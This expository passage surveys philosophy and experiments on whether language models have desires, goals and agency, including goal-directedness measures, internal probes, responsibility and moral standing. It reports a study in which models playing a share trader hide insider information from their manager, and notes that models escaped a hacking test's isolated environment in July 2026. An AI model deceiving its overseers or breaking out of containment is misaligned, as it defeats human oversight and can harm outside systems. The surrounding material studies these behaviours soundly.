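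If the desires belong to the character, they last as long as it does. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that a character can't persist, because computers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may each handle one step of the same conversation. Keeling and Street answer that the character persists because each step builds on what came before, much as the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* passes from one man to the next. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly ties quasi-desires to the thread of a conversation rather than to the model or its hardware.

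A character can change gradually and remain the same character, just as a child remains the same person while growing up. But if a user's trick suddenly turns a polite assistant vicious, Keeling and Street think a new character may have replaced the old one. Some characters are too simple to have desires. When a model told "You are a pirate" starts writing about rum, the instruction is enough to explain the behavior, so we don't need to suppose that the character wants rum.

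Keeling and Street's view works best for desires that arise within a conversation, such as the coding agent's desire to correct the fares. It is less convincing for Claude's aversion to harmful tasks, which showed up in many separate conversations. They say that between conversations the weights hold only a potential character, but the hiker's desire for water lasts while she sleeps. If desires are dispositions, a disposition that training has built into the weights seems to belong to the model even when nobody is talking to it.

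### Behaving as if it had preferences

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that training on human feedback teaches a model to "behave as if it held certain preferences" without creating inner states that resemble desires or purposes. In their view, the reward comes from outside and only adjusts statistical tendencies, while the model carries out a sequence of matrix operations with no aim.

For an interpretationist, the first half of this claim undermines the second. Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald define it, holds that a system has a desire if attributing that desire to it explains its behaviour well, whatever its inner states are. On this view, a model that behaves in every respect as if it preferred harmless tasks does prefer them.

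The condition "in every respect" excludes, for example, a model that says it would rather write poems than fill in tax forms but, when offered the choice, takes whichever task is listed first. Such a model behaves as if it had a preference only when asked about preferences. An interpretationist can agree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues that it has no preference for writing poems, and would say the same of a person who praised opera but never went when offered free tickets.

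The reply won't persuade a representationalist, who can point to Ned Block's look-up machine, which contains only stored responses but could behave exactly as if it wanted things. This is a strong objection to interpretationism as a theory of desire. It applies less well to language models, which don't work by looking up stored responses.

On a representationalist theory, Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim is about the model's internal states, so it needs evidence about those states. The model's mechanical operation isn't such evidence, because neurons fire mechanically too. The external source of the reward isn't either, because training on the reward changes the weights and therefore the computations that produce each later answer. To test the claim, researchers would have to look for a state that represents a task as harmful, suppress it, and see whether the model starts to accept tasks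 it used to avoid.

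## How can goal-directedness be measured in a language model?

Counting how often a language model succeeds at a task doesn't show whether it was pursuing a goal. If a model steers a figure through a maze to the exit, it may have chosen its moves to get there, but it may also have a habit of moving right in a maze whose exit happens to be on the right, or it may have followed directions in its prompt. If the figure gets lost, the model may be bad at mazes, or it may be good at them and have made little effort.

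### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The more that attributing a goal to a system improves our predictions of its behavior, the more goal-directed the system is by this measure.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. It can tell where the cheese is, and it moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. To test the idea that it wants the cheese, we need to know how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. We can't assume that it would never go the wrong way, because one mistake would then refute the idea. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction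 assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG.) They then pick the level that best predicts the real mouse and compare it with random guessing:

MEG = max over p of E[Σ (ln p(move | situation) − ln(1/number of possible moves))]

Here p is one of these maximally random ways of pursuing the goal, the sum covers all the mouse's decisions, and E is the average over what the mouse actually does. The best p for this mouse assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese. The average logarithm of p is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or −0.69, for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

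| What the mouse does | How often it gets the cheese | MEG towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always moves left | 50% | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that always moves left is completely predictable, but knowing about the cheese doesn't help predict it. If the experimenter always put the cheese on the left, though, the same habit would score 0.69. The measure can separate a goal from a habit only if the situation varies. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the avoider a negative score instead.

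A system scores zero for goal-directedness towards any outcome it can't affect, so a rooster that crows at dawn isn't directed towards making the sun rise. Doubling the value of a goal, such as finding cheese, doesn't change the score. A system that makes more decisions can score higher, because they provide more evidence of goal-directedness.

If nobody knows what the goal is, a program can search for the one that best predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. The best possible agent's score for reaching the area was 37.8 when it covered one square, 16.8 when it covered three and 18.9 when it covered four. The score fell when the area grew because reaching a goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it when more routes lead there. The scores from the search stayed between about 32 and 35.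 The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the whole area did.

Applying the measure to a language model requires choosing the outcome carefully. If the outcome is the text itself, any model that always picks the most likely token gets the maximum score, because the goal of writing exactly that text predicts it perfectly. The score also depends on whether the outcome takes the user's instructions into account. Suppose a model controls the mouse, and half the time the user tells it to fetch the cheese and half the time to avoid it. If the model always obeys, it scores zero for getting the cheese but 0.69 for following the user's instructions.

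The score also can't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some outcome tomorrow as for any outcome next week. And a low score doesn't show whether the system lacks ability or motivation. The mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time may have a poor sense of smell or may not be very hungry.

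### Comparing performance with ability

To separate ability from motivation, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Researchers tested models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 16.6 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2. It gains 1.2 centimetres over the random average out of a possible 1.6, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly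 and could reach only 15.8 centimetres scores 1 if it reaches that height, although its towers are lower.

Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by testing its skills separately. For example, they asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its error. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each of which added similar errors to the real heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

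| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Measuring |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, plus building |
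| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All five |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built suboptimal towers without doing so.

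No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it did no better than the others on the whole task, even though it was nearly perfect at building when that was all it had to do. The models ranked similarly across all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model.

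Longer conversations don't fully explain the lost effort. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measuring skill allowed, so a lack of encouragement was not the main problem.

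The method assumes that models try hard on the small tasks. A model that was equally careless when measuring a single block would seem to have little ability, and could get a perfect score despite its carelessness. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to finish promptly or answer briefly, so a model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing a different goal rather than lacking one. All eight models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

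### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Encouragement is still a kind of instruction. People's desires also show in how hard they work for what they want without being told to try harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for this unprompted effort in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

The researchers first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking based on some of them predicted about 94 per cent of the others. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models, which didn't know about the sponsor,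 judged which of two entries was better.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the entry named first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering an outcome the model preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of its writing, even when the gap between the two outcomes was large. The models weren't already doing their best, because they wrote better when urged to make an effort. They also didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund, since their writing got worse when the outcome was harmful.

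The pattern resembles that of the brain-injured patients who squeezed a grip on request but no harder for more money. It is a reason not to treat consistent choices, like those Anthropic found in its Claude models, as proof of motivation. But it doesn't show that the models lack motivation. A conscientious translator may care which charity gets her fee and still do equally good work whichever one it is. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models of the time, because of the cost.

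### Looking for the goal inside the model

In a behavioural test, a model with a false belief can look as if it has no goal. A model that steers into a dead end in a maze, for example, may be heading for where it "thinks" the exit is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a maze test with a search of the model's internal representations.

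Researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on mazes that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls. The model received the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time. It made more wrong moves in larger and denser mazes, as one would expect if its ability was limited. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the exit made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model relying on a simple habit such as moving right.

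Some mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the exit. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from texts about games that keys help players make progress. Fetching the key for the locked door looked like good planning, but it may have been partly a habit, which researchers could detect only by testing the model in a maze without a door.

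The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. Its estimates of the positions of the figure and the exit were on average less than two steps off, even in the largest mazes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. These may be sensible moves based on an imprecise picture of the maze.

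That number needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, some will match by chance. Across all moves, about 87 per cent were correct in the real maze and 82.5 per cent in the reconstructed one, so the real maze explained the model's behaviour slightly better. Allowing for several possible positions of the figure and the exit raised the reconstruction's score above the real maze's, but it also gave each move more ways to count as correct.

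Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent from activity after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The earlier activity was more informative for sequences of five or more moves, though the probe got all five right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Reasoning seems to have shifted the model's activity from representing the layout of the maze towards representing the model's next move.

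The causal evidence is the weakest, as in some of the rhyme experiments. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activity with activity from a maze where the figure or the exit was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They also studied only one model and one kind of maze. When they hid parts of the maze, the model retraced its path so often that they left those tests out.

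### Changing a subgoal from the inside

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found better causal evidence in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model that writes programs. They gave it two to four subtasks at a time, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. Attention heads are the components that carry information between parts of a text, and the researchers looked for heads whose output identified the next subtask.

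They found 122 such heads. Using only these heads' output, the same model could correctly describe the next subtask about 90 per cent of the time, three tokens before it began writing the relevant code. When the researchers copied this output from a program in one language into a program in another, the model carried out the copied subtask in up to 96 per cent of cases, using the second language's commands. The output therefore specified the subtask but not how to carry it out, as one would expect of a goal rather than a memorised string of code.

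However, the model seems to have repeatedly retrieved the goal from the prompt and compared it with the code so far, rather than maintaining the goal as it wrote. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 attention heads received from the list of subtasks, the model switched to a subtask from a different list about 94 per cent of the time.

A shopper who checks her list before each aisle works in a similar way. She has a goal at every moment, but much of it is on paper, so if someone swaps the list, she will come home with different food. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model has goals under theories that allow a system to look up its goal when needed, but not under theories that require it to hold one continuous state. They also found that models of this size don't reliably stick to a subgoal when they meet unexpected obstacles, which is a serious gap in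 their goal-directedness.

### When an instruction already explains the behaviour

All of these experiments supplied the model's goal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains that this makes it hard to find a goal of the model's own, because behaviour that the prompt, training or harness already accounts for is not evidence that the model has a further goal. For example, someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the audience while following a plan that only the scriptwriter made.

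Shkolnikov tested how the prompt affects a model's preference for hiding information, using a well-known scenario in which the model plays Alpha, an automated share trader. Alpha has traded on a confidential tip about a merger, and its manager asks whether it had inside information. One version of the prompt gave only the role. A second added the aim of protecting the profit and a rule that admitting the tip would forfeit it. A third also supplied a tactic, which was to attribute the trade to public analysis. Compared with the second version, the third raised the preference for hiding the tip by 48 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 24 points in Qwen 3.6 27B. Much of what might look like a model's own cunning therefore depended on a plan written into the prompt. Shkolnikov doesn't conclude that models can't work out such plans themselves.

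Another comparison tested whether the models were following a goal or playing a part. Telling Alpha to maximise returns raised Gemma's likelihood of hiding the tip by 12 points when hiding it protected the profit, and by 3 points when hiding it would lose the profit. A profit-seeker should have become less likely to hide the tip in the second case. Qwen showed the same pattern. The instruction may have made the models act like a dishonest trader rather than pursue money. This result is tentative because checks suggested that the models had not always identified which answer would lose Alpha the profit.

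Persistence isn't a reliable measure of goal-directedness either. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. Shkolnikov argues that this was strong evidence that the models were capable and dangerous, but not that they had a goal of their own, because the prompt set the objective and the harness kept them running. The same applies to the models that Szeider told to explore. Even without a harness, a model keeps producing tokens until it produces one that marks the end, whether or not it is pursuing a goal.

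The argument is convincing about prompts and harnesses, which researchers can remove to see what remains, but less so about training. Everything a model does depends on its training, so if a goal explained by training can't be the model's own, no experiment on a trained model could find one that is. Shkolnikov grants that bacteria have objectives of their own, although evolution explains where those objectives came from. A goal that came from training could likewise be a model's own.

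### What a decisive test would vary

Suppose a coding agent keeps merging duplicate pieces of code, even when users ask for something else. It may have its own goal of making programs easy to maintain, it may have a habit of merging anything that looks alike, or it may be following a line in its standing instructions. To find out which, its developers would have to write down what each explanation predicts, then vary several conditions.

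| What the developers change | If the agent wants maintainable programs | If it has a habit or is following an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: remove every request for tidy code | It continues to merge duplicates | It stops, if an instruction was responsible |
| Reward: tell it that the program will be deleted tonight | It stops merging, because nobody will maintain the program | It continues |
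| Route: give it two similar rules that will soon need to differ | It keeps them separate | It merges them |
| Time: interrupt it, then start new sessions with other tasks | It returns to the aim each time | It stops once the task or instruction is gone, though a habit may last |

No single row is enough. A habit could survive the removal of the instructions, for example, and an agent following an instruction to keep programs maintainable would pass the reward and route tests. The reward test follows the same logic as making a rat's food unattractive. The developers could add a version of Zhou and Ackerman's test. They would tell the agent that engineers will clean up an old program if the agent translates a document well, then check whether its translation improves.

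The developers would also need to test the agent's abilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues did, because an agent that merges the two rules may have the goal of keeping the program maintainable but fail to predict that merging them will cause trouble. If the developers found an internal state that seemed to represent maintainability, they could suppress it. If the agent then no longer merged duplicates, kept the two rules apart or suggested repairs, but did its other work as well as before, a single goal would explain its behavior much better than several unrelated habits would.

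Existing tests of stability measure part of goal-directedness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades whether a system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous, when someone tries to divert it, and over several conversation turns. A system that can state its goal but is easy to divert gets a low grade. A system with a high grade could still be pursuing a goal supplied by its user, since a well-trained assistant should stick to its user's request when a stranger tries to change it.

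Long tests are harder to interpret if the agent can save notes. An agent that writes "merge duplicates" in a file on Monday and reads it on Tuesday has given itself an instruction. The developers should run some sessions with the notes and some without. If the agent keeps merging duplicates only when it can read its notes, the goal depends on the file, and anyone who can edit the file can change the goal.

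## Are AI systems agents?

Suppose a housing association wants to cut the heating bill for a block of 60 flats. Each flat has a thermostat, and some tenants ask a chat assistant how to bleed their radiators. The association also gives a language model tools and the task of cutting the bill. From October to March, the model reads the meters, writes programs, books engineers and keeps notes. Companies usually call this last kind of system an "agent".

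AI researchers often call a system an agent without assuming that it has a point of view or can bear moral responsibility, while philosophers usually require more, as Facal (2026) observes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a conference about the two fields. Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents simply assume that these systems can act. The word matters because people tend to blame agents for harm and to worry about harming them.

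### Acting towards a target

The least demanding definition comes from a widely used AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" and acting on it (quoted in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, *Defining Agency*, 2009). An automatic door fits that definition. If an agent must also act towards a target, the door arguably no longer qualifies, because it just opens when somebody approaches, but a thermostat still does.

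The philosopher Luciano Floridi also requires that an agent be able to learn to act better. A wave, for example, changes a beach but can't learn to do it better. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argues that ChatGPT could learn in this way, because reinforcement learning had improved its answers. In his view, engineers had thereby made it possible to act successfully without understanding anything. Until then, people had met this kind of agency only in nature, or in the gods and spirits they believed in.

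Part of Floridi's evidence that ChatGPT lacked intelligence was that it couldn't name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Now that models prove famous theorems, that claim is harder to defend, unless intelligence means more than solving problems. Floridi's claim about agency doesn't depend on whether the models are intelligent. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a summary of a later lecture by Floridi, keeps both claims but suggests asking what kind of agents these systems are instead of whether they "really" think.

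### Beliefs, desires and new goals

On the standard philosophical account, an action is something the agent's beliefs and desires bring about. A tenant turns a dial because she wants to be warm and believes the dial controls the radiator. The beliefs and desires also have to cause the action in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose.

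Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that requiring beliefs and desires for agency excludes most animals. They ask instead whether anything is "up to" the system. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. It isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores. What is up to an agent depends on what it has learned and done, the ways it can act, and its surroundings. Its actions change these in turn, which is why two cats come to behave differently.

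Every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer or from nature. According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, an agent also develops new goals while pursuing the original ones. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open anything it finds. Some octopuses catch more prey by hunting with certain fish, and may then go looking for those fish.

The octopus is a less convincing example than the monkey. Looking for fish is a means of catching prey, and any program that plans ahead finds means to its goals. A chess program, for example, tries to win a pawn only in order to win the game. The monkey's interest in cracking things open has spread beyond food. The condition excludes chess programs only if it requires a new goal to persist when it no longer serves the old one.

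### Agents that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and colleagues take a different approach, from the enactive tradition. They compared many definitions of agency and found that they share the idea of a system doing something by itself according to goals or norms. From this they derive three conditions for agency. The system must set its own boundary with its surroundings, be the active source of what it does, and have norms that come from its own organisation.

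A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody groups them together, so the workplace doesn't set its own boundary. A kitten does set its own boundary, but when its mother warms it, the mother is acting, not the kitten. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremors, but they don't follow any norm of hers. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions because it maintains itself, powers its own movement and needs the sugar.

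For Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent is the source of an action because it alters the conditions of its exchange with its surroundings. It doesn't have to supply most of the energy. A bird gliding on the wind supplies very little, but it alters those conditions by tilting its wings. Agency may not be visible in the movement either, since a diver and someone who has slipped off a cliff fall in almost the same way, although the diver altered the conditions by jumping.

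Their full definition covers any network of interdependent processes that keeps itself going by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Living things that do this qualify, but a network doesn't have to be alive. Habits that sustain one another might form one, for example.

### Agents that bear commitments

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) sets the highest standard for agency because it is about moral responsibility. A man who lies to a friend commits himself to a course of action that she can ask him to justify, but if he knocks her over during an epileptic seizure, he has nothing to justify.

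Keshet thinks commitment requires that an agent's thoughts mean something to the agent itself and that it can regard its actions as its own. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when the yard is empty is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a freezing room is only faulty, because the number means something only to the people who read it.

### Five systems compared

The "bare" language model in the table has gone through pretraining only and has no tools. The last column describes systems like the association's heating model.

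| What an agent must do | Thermostat | Bacterium | Bare language model | Chat assistant | Model with tools on a long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense and act towards a target | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Learn to act more successfully (Floridi) | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Act because of beliefs and desires | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Form new goals while pursuing given ones (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil) | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
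| Keep itself going by regulating its exchanges (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bear commitments (Keshet) | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |

A bare language model receives text and returns probabilities, so one can view it as sensing and acting. But it has no obvious target when it continues a random web page, as Sutton's test for goals suggested. Its predictions did improve during pretraining, though not by learning from the effects of its own output. Floridi attributes ChatGPT's large improvement over GPT-3 to reinforcement learning.

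Whether a bacterium learns depends on what counts as learning. As the sugar around it increases, it resets its sensitivity so that it can keep detecting small differences, but it doesn't acquire new ways of responding. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude single-celled organisms for the same reason. How such an organism reacts to light, for instance, seems to depend entirely on its kind and not on its past experience.

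Whether a chat assistant acts on beliefs and desires depends on what beliefs and desires are, and Frankish grants it only a desire to play the chat game. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) concedes that language models count as agents if thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world. The case is stronger for the heating model, because its supposed beliefs and desires also predict what it does. If it believes that the sensor in flat 12 is broken and wants a lower bill, we would expect it to order a new sensor.

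Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil looked for new goals in two systems from 2023. Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and carry them out with laboratory equipment. They didn't count it as an agent, because it had a fixed set of four tools and kept no memory of earlier experiments. The other system was a virtual village whose characters, each run by a language model, stored memories and revised their plans. A user prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of them passed the invitation on to others, and those who accepted rearranged their day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters might be genuine agents inside the simulation, although their developers denied it.

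They expected that a system with Coscientist's access to the real world and the villagers' memory could be an agent. The heating model, which keeps notes all winter and writes its own programs, comes close. But if it starts a campaign to replace draughty windows, it may only be trying to lower the bill, and its developers would have to rule out that the new aim came from the prompt or the notes. The case for an ordinary chat assistant is weaker because, although it adapts to a user during a conversation, it may forget the conversation afterwards, and developers decide what it should learn from its users.

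The answers in the row for Barandiaran and colleagues are clearer. *Transforming Agency* applies their conditions to ChatGPT and finds that it is hard to say even what the system is. It could be the stored weights, the calculation in progress or the computers, which run in the same way whatever they calculate. Its standard of success, a loss function or a reward, comes from outside. ChatGPT also starts only when prompted, although each token it writes changes what it processes next. Memory and tools give a model more control over what it does, which brings it closer to being the source of its actions, but they don't give it a boundary or norms of its own.

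The six accounts can't be ranked so that meeting one means meeting all those below it. A bacterium meets Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions but has no beliefs and forms no new goals. The heating model may have beliefs and form new goals, but it does nothing to keep itself in existence. Which of the two is more of an agent depends on the account used. Symons and Abumusab propose describing agency by dimensions and degrees instead of a single threshold, and the table supports their proposal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that people treat agents differently from other things, so they need to know where to draw the line. People may need more than one line, since the features that make something blameworthy may not be the ones that make it worth protecting.

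### Is drawing a token a choice?

Keshet denies that either the chat assistant or the heating model can bear commitments. Part of the argument is that drawing tokens at random, which can produce different answers to the same prompt, doesn't amount to choosing among alternatives, because randomness only makes the outcome uncertain and doesn't make anyone its author.

If the heating model gives two engineers equal probabilities and the program happens to draw the first, the draw is not a decision in that engineer's favour. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants has decided to toss the coin, but hasn't decided which restaurant to go to.

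But the random draw is only the last step. Suppose the model is working out whether to turn off the heating in a flat that seems empty, and gives "no" a probability of 0.999. The draw will change the outcome about once in a thousand times. Otherwise, the calculation that produced the 0.999 determines the answer, and the question is whether that calculation amounts to choosing. If random draws were what prevented models from choosing, always taking the most likely token would let them choose, but Keshet doesn't think it does.

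People's brains raise the same difficulty. Nerve cells fire somewhat unpredictably, and a random burst of firing isn't a choice either. If the brain is instead deterministic, a tenant's decision to complain about the cold follows from her brain's earlier state and what has happened to her, much as a model's most likely token follows from its weights and the prompt. Keshet writes that a model's operation is "fully characterized" by a mapping from inputs to outputs. If that alone ruled out choice, people with deterministic brains couldn't choose either.

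Helen Steward, whom Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss, argues that even simple animals could not be agents in a fully determined world. She concludes that because agents exist, the world isn't fully determined. Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, as long as those events did so in the right way, usually through a process that responds to reasons.

Keshet agrees with compatibilists that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism, so a deterministic brain can have it. According to Keshet, language models still lack it because statistical correlations govern their behaviour, and they don't weigh reasons, recognise them as reasons or endorse what they produce. On this view, whether models have free will depends on whether they respond to reasons and own what they do, and sampling is irrelevant.

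Describing a model's output in terms of correlations doesn't rule out that the model also has reasons for it. Electrical signals govern the tenant's behaviour, and she still complains for a reason. Keshet also says that training involves no sampling and that its objective reflects only regularities in language. That leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the program has sampled.

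Researchers can test whether a system responds to reasons. They could tell the heating model that a newborn baby lives in flat 12, then that the family has moved out, and vary the wording each time. A system that responds to reasons should keep the flat warm while the baby lives there and save heat once the family has left, however the messages are worded. The evidence so far is mixed. Shkolnikov's simulated share traders, for example, may have been acting out a role rather than responding to the profit at stake.

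Keshet's point about ownership is harder to answer. In one conversation a model may generate the claim that people should keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, without treating either as binding. People are inconsistent too, but someone who breaks a promise usually remembers making it, and other people will remind them. A chat assistant that has lost access to the first conversation can't try to be consistent with it in the second.

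The heating model can come closer to commitment by leaving itself a note. If it writes in October that it will keep flat 12 above 18 degrees, it can read the note in February and act on it, even when this raises the bill. But it may treat the note as one more instruction, which somebody else could edit without the model noticing. Keshet argues that even if it is useful to describe a system as committed, that doesn't make the commitment meaningful to the system. An interpretationist would reply that the useful description is enough, so this part of the dispute is as open as the one about desires.

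### Who answers for the harm?

In January, a broken motion sensor causes the heating model to classify an occupied flat as empty and turn off the heating, and the elderly tenant falls ill. On Keshet's view, responsibility stays with the designers, the housing association and the other people and institutions involved. Most of the weaker accounts of agency lead to the same result. For example, Barandiaran and colleagues consider a bacterium a genuine agent, but nobody holds it responsible for an infection.

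Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, while people set its objectives and decide how to use it. The term fits the heating model well, and it makes it harder for the association to blame "the agent" when speaking to the tenant's family. In 2004, Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a middle position, in which an artificial agent can be accountable as the source of a harm, so that people may correct, isolate or delete it, without being responsible in a way that deserves blame.

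Giving a model more independence makes its users responsible for more. A tenant can ignore bad advice in a chat, but mistakes can build up when nobody checks each step. *Transforming Agency* describes a hypothetical system that bakes a cake with 98 per cent accuracy and leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each of 50 steps has a 98 per cent chance of being right and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of completing the whole job without a mistake is about 36 per cent. Current systems catch many of their own mistakes, but an association that removes human checks risks leaving important ones uncorrected.

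Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish relying on a machine from trusting someone who understands why an action would be wrong. People whose cat pushes things off tables learn to move their mugs. The association could likewise set a minimum temperature that the model cannot override. It shouldn't relax this limit just because the model writes well about elderly tenants' needs. Freire and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated models' responses to moral situations more highly than human ones, but producing a good moral argument doesn't commit a system to acting on it.

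### Could goals alone give a system moral standing?

People have duties towards a newborn baby even though it isn't responsible for anything. Something has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, and a common explanation for why it matters is that it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it.

On one view, interests depend on feelings, so losing the heating is bad for the tenant because it makes her cold and miserable. On another view, interests depend on desires. Suppose the tenant wants her brother, who has emigrated, to be happy. He is, but she never hears from him again. On this view, his happiness makes her life go better even though it doesn't affect how she feels. Some philosophers think people can even be harmed after they die, for instance when relatives ignore their last wishes.

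*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) treats consciousness and "robust agency" as separate possible routes to moral standing for AI systems. Robust agency means pursuing goals through certain mental states, and it has three levels. An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own desires, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes. A rational agent can adopt principles and judge whether its desires are justified.

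Each level of agency adds a possible reason for moral concern. An agent with desires can have them go unsatisfied, and one that reflects can care about how others relate to it. An agent that adopts principles can make agreements. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, rational agents deserve respect as well as compassion.

The argument has a moral premise, that robust agency is enough for moral standing, and a factual one, that some AI systems will soon have robust agency. Long, Sebo and colleagues claim only that there is a realistic possibility that both are true. If someone gives the moral premise a 20 per cent chance and the factual one a 30 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, she should think there is a 6 per cent chance that some AI systems will soon have moral standing by this route. That may be enough to justify modest precautions, which Long, Sebo and colleagues recommend,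 but it is hardly enough to justify giving the systems legal rights.

For the factual premise, they point to systems like Voyager, which used a language model to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager set itself goals, wrote programs to reach them and kept a library of skills. They say that such systems have key properties of robust agency, but they don't say that the systems are robust agents.

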